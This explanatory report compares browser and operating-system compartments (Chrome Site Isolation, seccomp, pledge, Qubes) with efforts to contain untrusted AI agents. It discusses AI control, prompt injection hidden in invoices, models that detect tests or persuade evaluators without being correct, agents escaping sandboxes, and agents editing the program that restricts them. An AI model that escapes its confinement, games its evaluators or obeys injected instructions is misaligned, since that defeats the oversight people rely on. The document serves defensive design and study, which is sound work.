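# Lessons from Browser and Operating-System Compartments for Controlling Untrusted AI

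## Compartments, blast radius and AI that cannot be trusted

Compartmentalization is a computer security technique in which engineers divide a system into parts and give each part only the access its job requires, so that a fault in one part does not spread to the others. Limiting access this way follows the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists set out in the 1970s. Designers of web browsers and operating systems use compartmentalization because they assume attackers will eventually take over some part. Examples include Site Isolation in Chrome, seccomp in Linux, pledge in OpenBSD, the Qubes operating system and the CHERI processor architecture.

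Developers of AI systems have begun to use the same technique to limit what an AI can do when nobody can vouch for it. The older designs have a long record of theory, measurements, known flaws and deliberate attacks. How much of that record applies to AI depends on how similar the two problems are.

### One attachment, opened twice

Suppose someone opens an emailed invoice in a document viewer. The computer starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The process can compute within that memory, but it must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel to use the disk or the network. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps processes apart. It grants or refuses each request according to the process's privileges, which are the actions the process may perform on particular things, such as reading one file or writing to one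 folder.

On a conventional desktop computer, a document viewer opening an invoice runs with all the privileges of the person who started it. It needs only that file, but it can also read the person's photographs, saved passwords and tax records, delete them, or send copies anywhere. This is normally harmless because the viewer does only what its programmers wrote. But an attacker may have designed the invoice to trigger a programming error in the viewer and run the attacker's instructions inside its process. The kernel cannot distinguish requests made by those instructions from the viewer's own, so it grants them because they carry the user's privileges.

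If the same viewer instead starts in a compartment, a part of the system that holds only the access someone has granted to it, it can read and change this one invoice and draw in its own window, but it cannot reach other files or the network. When the user wants a second document, a separate program outside the compartment shows the list of files and gives the viewer the one the user picks. This program is a broker, a trusted program that performs sensitive actions for a confined one after checking each request. The user hardly notices, because picking the file also grants access to it. The malicious invoice still takes over the viewer completely, but the attacker now controls a program that can reach only one invoice and one window.

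The blast radius is everything an attacker or a misbehaving component can reach once it controls one compartment. It covers all of the user's files if the viewer is unconfined, but only the invoice if the viewer is confined. Without leaving the compartment, the attacker can still change the bank account number on the page, and the user could lose money by paying the wrong account. If the viewer had network access, the attacker could also send out the invoice's contents, so engineers add egress control, which is a set of rules on which outside destinations a compartment may reach.

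A sandbox is a compartment built to run untrusted code. An escape happens when that code gains access outside the sandbox that the rules were meant to deny. If the captured viewer reads the photographs, that is an escape. If an impatient user had granted the viewer the whole documents folder and the attacker read the tax records there, that would not be an escape, because the rules allowed the access. An escape requires a fix to the boundary, whereas an overly broad grant requires a change to the rules.

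The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold, here the processor, the kernel and the broker. The viewer is outside it, so a large program that reads files from strangers no longer has to be free of errors, and this is most of what the user gains. In *SoK*, a review of 211 research efforts and 61 compartmentalized systems in mainstream use, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) note that the trusted computing base varies from design to design. It typically includes the processor and the software that enforces the division, and sometimes a compiler, a kernel or extra libraries.

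The attack surface consists of only those functions of the trusted computing base that a confined component can call or influence. Here, those are the few system calls still open to the viewer and the requests that the broker accepts. The whole of a kernel with millions of lines of code belongs to the trusted computing base, but a viewer limited to a handful of system calls can reach only a fraction of it. Engineers can therefore strengthen a boundary by reducing either what has to work correctly or what the confined program can reach.

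Compartments that share a component can also fail together. Twenty viewers in twenty sandboxes on one kernel, for example, are all exposed to the same kernel flaw. Google advises engineers to divide systems into independent parts with clear boundaries, and to guard against system-wide failures by giving some compartments different security properties from the rest.

Boundaries also differ in what they protect. Lefeuvre and colleagues separate integrity (a component cannot write outside its compartment) from confidentiality (it cannot read outside) and availability (it cannot stop other compartments from running normally). Integrity comes first because the other two are hard to provide without it. Even a boundary that provides all three has openings, since the viewer must exchange something with the rest of the computer to be useful. Faulty checks at those openings can produce a confused deputy,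 a privileged program tricked into using its authority for a less privileged one. Information can also leak through a covert channel, something not meant for communication, such as the timing of events.

### From the viewer to the agent

An AI agent could replace the viewer and read the mail, open the invoice, compare it with the order and pay it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that performs complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and acts on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Such an agent can go wrong in more ways than a viewer. It may pay the wrong supplier by mistake. Hidden instructions in the invoice may hijack it, which is called prompt injection. Or it may be misaligned, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines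 as knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. A compartment limits the damage in the same way in all these cases, without anyone having to establish the cause first.

Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, plan for misalignment with two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals. They then surround it with measures that reduce harm if it is misaligned anyway, an approach often called AI control. A control protocol is a set of safeguards around an AI system meant to limit harm even if the AI is trying to cause it. Shah and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that monitor an AI and respond to what it does. They write that researchers in the field evaluate a protocol's usefulness under standard conditions and its safety under the worst-case assumption that the AI is misaligned. This assumption is a condition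 of the test, and the model may in fact be perfectly well behaved.

Compartments can serve as one safeguard among several. They limit what the AI can access but don't control how it uses that access.

### Where the comparison with browsers weakens

A browser's renderer turns the code of a web page into text and images. The browser's own engineers wrote it, so it usually behaves as intended unless an attacker exploits an error in it, and the sandbox is there to contain it if that happens. Lefeuvre and colleagues describe containing vulnerable code, such as the part of a web server that interprets incoming requests, as a popular use of sandboxes. Browsers also run untrusted scripts from unknown websites, but those scripts ordinarily have to exploit an error before they can control the renderer.

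Shah and colleagues propose treating the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who may be working against the company. They would give it its own identity and access rights, keep extensive logs, and use systems that look for signs of attack. Patching an error in a renderer makes a takeover less likely, but there is no equivalent patch for a disposition that a model acquired in training, since developers, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot fully predict or control what behaviours training will produce. Testing a model is also less reliable, because a renderer does not behave better when someone examines it, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy.

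A compartment's security also depends on the skill of whatever is inside it. Shah and colleagues expected in April 2025 that AI systems would eventually be able to escape traditional sandboxes, because these have a large trusted computing base, which invariably contains vulnerabilities. They suggest cutting the model off from networks except for one narrow interface, and proving mathematically that the remaining trusted code meets its specification.

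Even so, distrust from the start is a smaller difference between the two settings than it first appears. Once an attacker controls a renderer, the sandbox must confine hostile and possibly expertly written code, as would a sandbox around a misaligned AI. Evidence about whether boundaries hold under attack should therefore carry over fairly well, though evidence about how often they are attacked probably will not.

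The amount of access a component needs is a harder problem. A renderer needs only the contents of a page, some memory and a way to draw, and a broker can handle nearly everything else. The invoice agent needs the mailbox, the order records and the means to pay, so even a flawless compartment could leave the company's bank account within the agent's blast radius. Bengio and colleagues call sandboxing an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, but add that it also limits the tasks the agent can accomplish and is not always an option where the system has to act directly in the world.

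Agents also often get more access than their tasks require. Casper and Mindermann cite a Huawei Cloud warning that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs on the host machine with its user's permissions when deployed without isolation, and that whoever compromises it gains full control of the machine. An unconfined document viewer poses the same problem, but an agent also acts on its own. Casper and Mindermann want an agent's permissions to match its task as the task changes, with explicit authorization for anything further. This is harder than confining a document viewer, because engineers can work out a viewer's needs once, in advance.

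Some developers have nonetheless set fairly tight limits. Casper and Mindermann describe OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which by default has no network access and can edit files only in its active workspace. They also cite Anthropic's argument that file and network limits have to work together, because a compromised agent can use unrestricted access to either one to get around limits on the other. Despite the invoice example, Shah and colleagues are hopeful about narrowing access, because AI systems can be more specialized than human employees. A coding agent might need only read access to the internet and write access to a short list of sites, which would not be feasible for a human software engineer. How narrow access is in practice will depend largely on whether customers want many narrow agents or one general assistant, and commercial pressure may favour generous access. Bengio and colleagues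 warn that companies deploying AI may face pressure to cut back on permission and access limits that are costly or slow to develop.

Renderers and AI systems also differ in their output. A renderer mostly produces a picture in a window, which can deceive a person but which the rest of the computer does not run. People use an AI system in order to take its output elsewhere, so that output leaves the compartment with permission. Engineers add code it wrote to their products, managers act on its summaries, and other programs carry out its instructions.

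Lefeuvre and colleagues consider checking everything that crosses a boundary a key problem of compartmentalization, even for ordinary software. A broker can easily confirm that a request names a permitted file, but it has no comparably simple way to confirm that a thousand lines of code contain no deliberate weakness, or that an analysis is sound. Human reviewers can help, but Bengio and colleagues report that people tend to trust AI systems more than is warranted, which is called automation bias, and that some decisions come too fast for human review. They also cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

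AI developers may themselves use the output. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers in 2026 use their internal models throughout their organizations, including to build new models and to automate safety evaluation and oversight. A harmful output could then affect later systems, or the checks on them, without the model escaping its compartment. The altered account number on the invoice was an earlier example of this problem. Compartments can do less about it than about any other difference between an AI agent and a renderer.

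### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can show that a certain kind of leak is impossible in a given model of a computer, or that no system of a given type can prevent it. Both results depend on the model's assumptions, which a real machine may not match. For example, proofs based on a specification that leaves out timing do not cover leaks through timing.

Studies of deployment and usability measure the drawbacks of a boundary. Lefeuvre and colleagues compare approaches to software compartmentalization on security, performance, compatibility with existing programs and usability, and find that none is best on all four. They also find that compartmentalization is still far from common engineering practice, despite its long-recognized benefits. Measuring these drawbacks can help explain why people leave a protection out or switch it off, but it does not show whether the protection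 would withstand an attack.

Vulnerability records list flaws that someone found and reported. They prove that boundaries of a given kind do fail, and often show how long the repair took. The counts are harder to interpret because they rise when more people search as well as when there are more flaws to find. A product with few entries may have attracted little attention.

In a controlled test, researchers deliberately attack a boundary under known conditions. One success shows that the boundary can fail under those conditions. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the boundary holds, since a real attacker may try harder. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, and keeping them separate from the people who built the defences. These measures help less when the component being tested is an AI that can recognize the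 test.

Incident reports describe failures that occurred outside planned attacks on a boundary, including the actual configuration and losses, and can reveal kinds of failure that no tester had thought of. Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because organizations decide what to publish and seldom say how many similar deployments ran without trouble. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks.

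Benchmarks run AI systems through a fixed set of tasks and score the results. Researchers can use them to compare an agent with separated privileges to one without, measuring how many attacks each design stops and how much useful work it prevents. The scores apply only to the tasks and attacks in the set. An attacker who knows the design can choose an attack the benchmark left out. Bengio and colleagues caution that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

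## How Site Isolation, seccomp and pledge work

Site Isolation, a feature of Google's Chrome browser, controls which websites' data a process can obtain. seccomp on Linux and pledge on the OpenBSD operating system control which requests a process can make to the kernel. The three also differ in who imposes the limit, which is important when the confined component is an untrusted AI.

### One website per process

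Chrome has put web content in sandboxed processes since its first release in 2008. Barth, Jackson and Reis describe the original design, in which a rendering engine with few privileges handled web pages and a more privileged part of the browser dealt with the operating system. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could no longer easily steal files or install malware. But pages from different websites often shared a renderer process, where only the renderer's own code kept them apart. An attacker who controlled that process could read anything the other sites had loaded into it, such as the user's webmail.

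*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google's engineers closed this gap by limiting each renderer process to one site. A site is the scheme of a web address (such as https) plus the registered domain name. The port, path and any subdomain don't count, so https://foo.example.com:8080 belongs to the site https://example.com, and Google's mail and document services on google.com are a single site.

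Browsers normally use a narrower unit, the origin, to decide whether one page may read another. An origin is the combination of scheme, full host name and port, so Google's mail and documents are two origins. Reis and colleagues would have preferred to give each origin its own process, but an old web feature let pages on different subdomains declare themselves part of the same domain and then directly access each other's contents, which requires them to share a process. Up to 13.4% of page loads used the feature, so separating origins would have broken many websites. Chrome has since turned the feature off by default, and according to Winaero's *google chrome 141 with better security and more ai features*, version 141 began giving each origin its own process on devices with more than 4 GB of memory.

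Reis and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. A "memory disclosure attacker" can read everything in a renderer's memory but cannot run arbitrary code there or send false messages to the rest of the browser. Spectre, a family of attacks on the way processors run instructions ahead of time, can let an ordinary script read this memory even if the browser has no bugs. A "renderer exploit attacker" has used a bug to take control of the whole renderer process, including the messages it sends.

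Chrome's developers assume that determined attackers will get as far as the second kind. *Site Isolation*, an overview from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, lists between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs in each of five successive releases, despite years of work to prevent them.

Keeping other sites' data out of the renderer process is enough to stop a memory disclosure attacker. A renderer exploit attacker can also request that data from the browser, so the browser has to refuse those requests. Chrome 67 separated all sites into different processes on desktop computers in 2018, and Chrome 77 added the defence against fully compromised renderers in 2019.

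The idea applies beyond browsers. *Understanding Google's Post-Spectre threat model*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes Google's engineers as writing that any software is potentially affected if it runs code from more than one source and tries to keep the pieces separate within a single address space (the memory of one process). That would include a service that ran code from several customers' AI agents in one process.

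### Frames and files from other sites

Chrome's browser process, the privileged program that coordinates the renderers, works out each document's site from its address. Before any content loads, it permanently locks a renderer process to that site. If the user follows a link to another site, the browser process replaces the renderer, though the tab looks the same. Two tabs that show the same site may share a process to save memory.

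Many web pages embed documents from other sites in rectangles called frames. Suppose a shop's page has a frame containing a bank's payment form. Older versions of Chrome usually ran both documents in one renderer. With Site Isolation, the bank's form runs in a renderer locked to the bank, and the shop's renderer holds only a placeholder for it, which Reis and colleagues call a proxy. The proxy supports the few things that one site may do to another's frame, such as sending it a message. When the shop's script sends a message, the shop's renderer passes it to the browser process, which forwards it to the bank's renderer.

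This was the most disruptive part of the project, because much of the browser relied on a whole page being in one process. For example, if the shop's renderer assembled the final picture of the page, an attacker inside it could read the user's account details from the image. Each renderer therefore draws only its own frames, and a separate process combines them. Searching for a word on a page also had to be redesigned. The browser process now collects results from each renderer, and it must not reveal to the shop's renderer whether the bank's frame contained the word.

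Separate processes don't fully protect a site's data, because the web depends on pages being able to request files such as images and scripts from other sites. A malicious page could request a bank's account data as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the data would already be in the page's renderer, where either attacker could read it.

Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach the renderer, a defense Reis and colleagues call Cross-Origin Read Blocking. Code outside the renderer withholds HTML, XML and JSON, which usually carry private data and have no proper use as a picture or script from another site. Servers often mislabel files, and many script libraries are labeled as HTML, so the filter also checks the beginning of the file and blocks it only if the contents match the label. It blocks less than 1% of responses this way, whereas trusting the labels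 alone would have blocked 20% and broken many pages.

The drawback is that the filter lets a file through when it can't determine whether to block it. It also lets through images, video, scripts and style sheets from other sites, whatever they contain. Website operators can prevent some of this by sending instructions with their files, but only for their own sites.

### Checking a renderer that may lie

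An attacker who has exploited a renderer can send the browser process a message labelled as coming from the bank's page and requesting the user's saved bank password. The browser process is a broker with access to every site's passwords and cookies (small files that keep a user logged in). If it relied on the renderer to identify the site being shown, it would become a confused deputy. Mistakes by the browser process have severe consequences because, as Chromium's *Security for Agents* explains, it runs without a sandbox.

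The browser process therefore relies on its own record of which site each renderer may show. It can check the site named in each request against this record, as it does for saved passwords. Alternatively, it can give the renderer a communication channel that works for only one site, so the renderer cannot name another. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes such a channel for cookies. The channel resembles a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. With this channel, programmers don't have to remember to check the site in each request.

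A healthy renderer has its own checks and doesn't normally send forbidden requests, so the browser process can treat a forbidden request as a sign that the renderer is compromised or broken, and terminate the renderer. It would be hard to find an equally simple test for an AI agent, which might ask for a forbidden file because an attacker has hijacked it or just because it guessed the wrong folder.

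The checks must cover every kind of request, and building them has taken years. When Reis and colleagues wrote in 2019, renderers still enforced some of the restrictions that websites place on untrusted frames, so a compromised renderer could ignore them. Chromium's developers also list a compromised renderer's ability to fake some user actions, such as clicks, as an open problem. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that Chrome's security team had started moving the code for many of these checks to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and had eliminated almost all cases in which a check failed because it lacked information it needed.

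To save memory, Chrome on Android gives dedicated processes only to some sites, mainly those that users log into, and lets the rest share. It therefore needs two kinds of check, which Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* calls "jail" and "citadel" checks. Jail checks stop a process locked to one site from accessing other sites' data, and citadel checks stop shared processes from accessing the protected sites' data. Jail checks are enough only if every process is locked. Any system that confines only some of its components likewise needs both kinds, because an attacker can start from an unconfined one.

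Site Isolation also makes an exception for Chrome's developer tools, which programmers use to inspect and change web pages. The tools can read all the data on a page and run scripts in any of its frames. Chromium's developers run them in a separate process but assume that nobody will compromise it, because distrusting a component with that much access would add no protection in practice. An AI assistant that could read and operate every open tab would have much the same access, so locking renderers to sites would do little to limit the damage it could do.

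### seccomp filters on Linux

Site Isolation relies on the operating system to keep processes apart, but a compromised renderer can still attack the kernel through system calls. The Linux kernel document *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* notes that every program can make many system calls it never uses. Blocking these reduces the kernel's attack surface with little effect on the program.

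The first version of seccomp, from 2005, had one setting, now known as strict mode. A process in strict mode can make only four system calls, which let it read from files that are already open, write to them, exit, and resume its work after an interruption from the kernel. The kernel kills the process if it tries any other call. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the manual for the system call, recommends strict mode for number-crunching programs that may have to run untrusted code. Most other programs can't work this way because they need other system calls while they run, for example to request more memory.

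Filter mode, which Linux added in 2012, lets developers choose the permitted calls. The process gives the kernel a filter, a short program in a simple language that engineers originally designed for sorting network traffic. The kernel runs the filter each time the process makes a system call. The filter receives the number that identifies the call, the type of processor, the location of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments, which are the values that specify what the call should do. It returns one of these verdicts:

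- allow the call, with or without making a log entry
- refuse the call and return an error code
- refuse the call and send the process a signal
- refer the call to another program, either a debugging tool or a supervisor
- kill the thread (one of the sequences of instructions that a process can run side by side) or the whole process

If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest result. Blocking a system call takes precedence over referring it to a supervisor, so a supervisor cannot allow a call that another filter blocks.

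An attacker who captures a process cannot escape its filters by starting another process or loading a different program, because Linux keeps the filters in place in both cases. Linux also has no system call for removing a filter. A process can add filters if its existing ones permit it, but the strictest result applies, so a new filter can only reduce access.

Some programs run with more privileges than the user who starts them, and drop those privileges when they no longer need them. If such a program inherited a malicious filter, the filter could block that step and report success, and the program would carry on as if it had dropped the privileges while still holding them. The kernel therefore accepts a filter from an ordinary process only after the process has permanently given up the ability to gain privileges from programs it loads.

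The main weakness of a filter is that it cannot distinguish one file from another. To open a file, a program passes the kernel a pointer, the address in the program's memory where the file's name is stored. The filter receives this address but cannot read the name stored there. The kernel's developers imposed this limit on purpose, because another thread of the same process could otherwise change the name after the filter had approved it but before the kernel read it. The kernel would then open a file that the filter had not approved. Because of this limit, a filter can only permit or forbid opening files in general. It cannot permit the invoice while forbidding the tax records.

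For this reason, the kernel's documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes. A separate process called a supervisor, which Linux has supported since 2019, can act as a broker and make the checks that the filter can't. It can read the requested file name, open the file itself if the rules allow it, and hand the open file to the confined process. It has to copy the name into its own memory before deciding, because otherwise the name could change after the check.

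Filters also need maintenance, because programs usually make system calls through a library of standard functions, and the library's developers can change which calls those functions make. In 2017, for example, the standard Linux library switched its function for opening files from one system call to another. A filter that permitted only the older call would have stopped an unchanged program from opening files.

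### Promises and paths on OpenBSD

OpenBSD's manual page *pledge(2)* describes a system call that divides the kernel's services into about three dozen groups. For example, "stdio" covers memory, timers and the use of files that are already open, "rpath" covers opening files for reading, and "inet" covers internet access. A program lists the groups it will still need, called its promises, and loses access to the rest. OpenBSD's developers chose the groups by studying how many existing programs worked.

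A program can call pledge again to give up more groups, but it can never regain one. Many programs need wide access briefly at startup and very little afterwards, and pledge lets them narrow their access in steps. A program that promises nothing can only compute on memory it shares with another process and then exit.

If a program breaks a promise, the kernel normally kills it, and the program cannot intercept the signal. An optional pledge setting makes the kernel return an error instead. OpenBSD's developers urge extreme caution with this setting in an announcement that appears in bsdb0y's *openbsd intro to update on pledge*. Many programs never check whether a system call succeeded, and one that continues after an unexpected failure may be easier to exploit.

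Promises control whether a program can open files, but not which ones, so OpenBSD's developers added a second call, unveil, in 2018. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the first call hides the entire file system except for one path, either a file or a folder. Further calls can reveal more paths, each with its own permission to read, write, execute or create. The kernel applies these limits as it looks up the file, so unveil can distinguish the invoice from the tax records, which a seccomp filter cannot do.

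unveil differs from pledge in two respects. A program can keep revealing more paths until it locks the list, so an attacker who takes over before that point can undo the restriction. And if a program tries to reach a hidden file, it usually gets the ordinary error for a file that doesn't exist, and it can continue running.

### A file converter under both designs

Suppose a company wants to convert emailed invoices to plain text. As with the document viewer, the risky step is interpreting the invoice. The converter can open everything it needs before that step, and from then on it only has to read and write.

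The converter first opens the invoice for reading and creates an empty text file for the result. For each file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The program then uses these numbers and no longer needs the files' names.

On Linux, the converter now installs a filter that permits reading, writing, requesting memory and exiting, and kills the process if it tries anything else. If it has reserved all its memory in advance, it can use strict mode instead. On OpenBSD, it starts by promising "stdio" plus the groups for opening and creating files, and once both files are open it calls pledge again with "stdio" alone. On both systems, it starts reading the invoice only after the restriction is in force, because a malicious invoice could otherwise take over a converter that still had all its access.

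If the invoice does take over the converter, the attacker cannot open the tax records, connect to the internet or start another program, because the converter can no longer make the system calls those actions need. The attacker can still write anything into the text file, including a different bank account number. The converter can also run forever and waste processor time. According to the Linux manual, a process in strict mode can block an ordinary alarm signal, so a time limit has to use a signal that the process cannot block.

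Files and connections opened beforehand are another risk. If the program that launched the converter left it an open network connection, the attacker can send the invoice's contents over that connection, because both designs permit writing to anything already open. A Linux filter can prevent this by permitting reads only from the invoice and writes only to the text file, since the file descriptor is a plain number among the arguments it checks. The "stdio" promise permits reading and writing on any open descriptor, so the converter's author has to close everything else.

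"stdio" also permits far more than strict mode, about 70 system calls instead of four. An attacker can use them to find out the time and the user's identity, for example, or to write to the system log. Most are harmless in themselves, but each one adds to the attack surface. In return, the programmer has to write only one word, which keeps its meaning when the library changes because the same project maintains the library and the kernel.

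If an AI agent reads the converted text, hidden instructions in the invoice will reach the agent even if nobody attacked the converter. The instructions are part of the text, so a converter that works perfectly will copy them too.

### Who writes the rules

The converter restricts itself. This works because its author is honest, is guarding only against mistakes in the converter's code, and applies the restriction before any hostile input arrives. A self-imposed restriction can also be very tight, because the author knows exactly when the program has opened its last file. It doesn't protect against a malicious author, who would leave it out.

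Chrome's engineers write the rules for all websites, and the browser process locks each renderer from outside before any page loads. A website's operator can choose to share that site's data with others but can't claim another site's data. So the protection doesn't depend on a website, or the renderer that displays it, behaving well.

seccomp works both ways. The Linux manual includes a small launcher that installs a filter and then loads a program of the user's choice, with the filter still in force. Its author tries it on whoami, a command that prints the user's name. When the filter blocks the call that loads programs, whoami never starts. When it blocks writing, whoami runs but prints nothing. When it blocks a call that whoami doesn't use, the name appears as usual. whoami contains no code for any of this and has no way to refuse.

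A launcher that restricts a program from outside must install the filter before the program starts, so the filter has to permit everything the program needs while starting up. For the file converter, this would mean allowing it to open files for its entire run, and the filter could not distinguish between files. The launcher could avoid this by opening the two files itself and passing on the descriptors, but only if the converter can work with descriptors and opens nothing else as it starts. Someone restricting a program from outside also has to guess what it needs. The Linux manual warns that a filter can cause failures in rarely used parts of a program, which tests may not reveal.

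OpenBSD offers less for restricting a program from outside. By default, a program launched by another starts without pledge restrictions, with the hope, stated in the manual, that it "makes a new pledge soon". The launching program can instead set the new program's initial promises. OpenBSD's developers gave the example of starting a text editor without network access. The launching program cannot pass on unveil's limits, which disappear when a new program loads. The developers intend unveil for programs designed to use it, and call hiding arbitrary files from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept".

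An AI agent usually consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. The program's developer may be honest and could have it call pledge before the model produces any output. But many agents also run programs written by the model, which is untrusted. On Linux, the seccomp filters on the agent's own program would automatically apply to these programs too. On OpenBSD, they would start with no pledge restrictions unless the developer had set promises for them in advance, and any limits from unveil would no longer apply.

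An agent that can edit files might also edit the program that restricts it, so a self-imposed restriction might last only until the next restart. The rules for such an agent therefore have to be stored where it cannot write, and a process outside its control has to apply them before the agent starts.

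## How Qubes, microVMs and CHERI work

Site Isolation, seccomp and pledge all depend on the kernel, so an attacker who exploits a serious kernel flaw may get past any of them. Qubes OS and microVMs reduce this dependence by giving each compartment its own kernel. CHERI changes the processor so that it checks every memory access, even within a single program.

### A desktop made of virtual machines

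Qubes OS is a free desktop operating system that runs a person's programs in several virtual machines, called qubes. Each virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, memory and disks. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer and keeps them apart. Qubes uses one called Xen, which runs directly on the hardware, beneath all the kernels.

According to Qubes OS's *Introduction*, the developers assume that all software contains bugs and that attackers will exploit them, so they try to "confine, control, and contain the damage". An attacker who has taken over a document viewer on an ordinary Linux computer will probably try the kernel next, because it controls everything else. In Qubes, an attacker who also took over the kernel would still control only one qube. To get further, the attacker would need a flaw in the hardware, in Xen, or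 in one of the few services that qubes share.

One virtual machine, dom0, administers the others. It draws the desktop, starts and stops qubes, and stores the rules about what they may request from one another. Qubes OS's *Getting started* warns that a compromise of dom0 would be "game over". The developers therefore gave it no network connection and tell users never to run ordinary programs there.

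Drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as network cards, are unusually exposed to attack. A network driver has to process whatever arrives from outside, and on most computers it runs inside the kernel. Qubes moves this code into less privileged virtual machines. By default, the installer assigns all network controllers to a qube called sys-net and all USB controllers to one called sys-usb, according to Qubes OS's *How to use PCI devices*. USB controllers get their own qube because an untrusted USB device connected to dom0 could attack any of the USB drivers there, according to Qubes OS's *Device handling security*.

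Moving the driver would achieve little if the network card could still reach all of the computer's memory, as such devices often can. A hardware component called an IOMMU limits each device to the memory of the qube that controls it. *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation*, a paper from Invisible Things Lab, the company where Qubes began, says that Xen and the IOMMU together make it possible to isolate network and USB code.

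An attacker who takes control of sys-net can block the user's traffic and read any of it that isn't encrypted, but can't open the user's files or switch off the firewall, which runs in a separate qube, sys-firewall. Since version 4.1, Qubes OS has by default rebuilt sys-firewall and sys-usb from a clean copy each time they start, so malware in them doesn't survive a restart.

Most qubes share their programs. The user installs a web browser once, in a template, and every qube based on that template can run the browser but can't modify the template. Malicious software in one qube therefore can't spread to the others through the template. But if the user installs malicious software in the template, it reaches every qube based on it.

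The trusted computing base is smaller than on an ordinary desktop, but it isn't tiny. Qubes OS's *Security-critical code* lists Xen, several services in dom0, and the program that checks signatures on dom0's updates. The developers say they lack the resources to audit the parts written by others and trust them more or less "blindly". The list also includes the service that receives copied files, although it runs in an ordinary qube, because a flaw in it would let one qube attack another whenever the user approved a copy. OpenNET's *Обновление ОС Qubes 4.3.2, использующей виртуализацию для изоляции приложений* (2026) reports that the October 2026 release repaired dangerous flaws in Xen and a critical one in a file-copying tool.

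### One invoice, from download to disposal

Suppose a bookkeeper receives an invoice by email from an unknown supplier. The message comes in through sys-net and sys-firewall to a qube called work-email, where the mail program runs. The bookkeeper saves the attachment there but doesn't open it, because opening it is the risky step and can be done in another qube.

The bookkeeper right-clicks the file and chooses to view it in a disposable, a qube that keeps no data after it shuts down. The work-email qube cannot create a virtual machine, so it sends a request to dom0, which checks its rules. According to the Qubes OS documentation, some rules let qubes open files and links in a new disposable without further approval. Dom0 starts the disposable, the file is sent to it, and a viewer opens.

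The viewer's window appears on the same desktop as everything else. Dom0 draws a coloured frame around it that the qube can't forge, so a compromised viewer can't pass its window off as one from the banking qube. Starting a virtual machine takes longer than starting a program, so version 4.3.0 added preloaded disposables, which the system prepares before anyone needs them (Qubes OS, 2025).

If the invoice is malicious, the attacker may take control of the viewer and then the disposable's kernel. The attacker would then have the invoice and some standard programs, but none of the other messages in work-email. If the disposable has a network connection, the attacker can also send the invoice out or use the disposable to attack other computers. A user who only wants to read documents can choose a disposable without a connection.

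When the bookkeeper closes the viewer, Qubes destroys the disposable along with anything the attacker installed in it. However, Qubes OS's *How to use disposables* explains that if the user edits and saves the document, the changed version overwrites the original in work-email. A compromised disposable could return a harmful file the same way, but a view-only option prevents this.

If the bookkeeper wants a copy that is safe to open anywhere, a disposable can convert the PDF into plain images and send work-email only the colour of each pixel. The work-email qube then rebuilds a document from the pixels and moves the original to a folder for untrusted files. The new file is larger, and searching its text requires character recognition software.

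The conversion removes program code and any text that was in the file but not drawn on the page. As with the file converter, anything drawn on the page gets through, including a false account number or printed instructions aimed at an AI agent.

### Who may ask, and who decides

Dom0 handles requests between qubes by looking them up in a list. Each rule names a source, a destination and a decision, which is to allow the request, deny it or ask the user. Qubes OS's *RPC policies* gives the following rules for copying files, in which the user has labelled some qubes "work":

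| Source | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A work qube | None named | Ask |
| A work qube | A work qube | Allow |
| A work qube | Any qube | Deny |
| Any qube | A work qube | Deny |
| Any qube | Any qube | Ask |

Dom0 reads the list from the top and applies the first rule that matches. A copy from one work qube to another matches the second rule and goes ahead. A copy from a work qube to a personal one doesn't match the second rule but does match the third, so dom0 denies it. If the user swapped those two rules, work qubes could no longer send files to each other. A program can also leave the destination open, and dom0 then lets the user choose from the qubes that the rules permit.

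Like Chrome's browser process, dom0 identifies the source of a request from its own records, not from what the request claims. But the rules cover only which qube may send a file to which other qube, so they treat an invoice and the company's customer list the same way.

Qubes also leaves the user to decide which task belongs in which qube. Chrome can derive its boundaries from web addresses, but a person's work and private life have no such labels. The installer creates qubes named work, personal, untrusted and vault, but only as suggestions. The colours given to qubes have no technical effect either, so a new black qube and a new red one offer identical protection until the user treats them differently.

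Qubes OS's *How to organize your qubes* (2022) therefore offers examples instead of a standard layout. One example is Alice, a freelance software developer with several clients. If Alice kept every project in one qube, a malicious software library in one client's project could read the code of all the others without any failure in Qubes. A separate qube for each client prevents this but gives Alice more qubes to manage. An organization can also make such choices for its users. Journalists use SecureDrop Workstation to read documents from anonymous sources. It runs on Qubes and, according to SecureDrop's *Advisory*, keeps USB devices in sys-usb.

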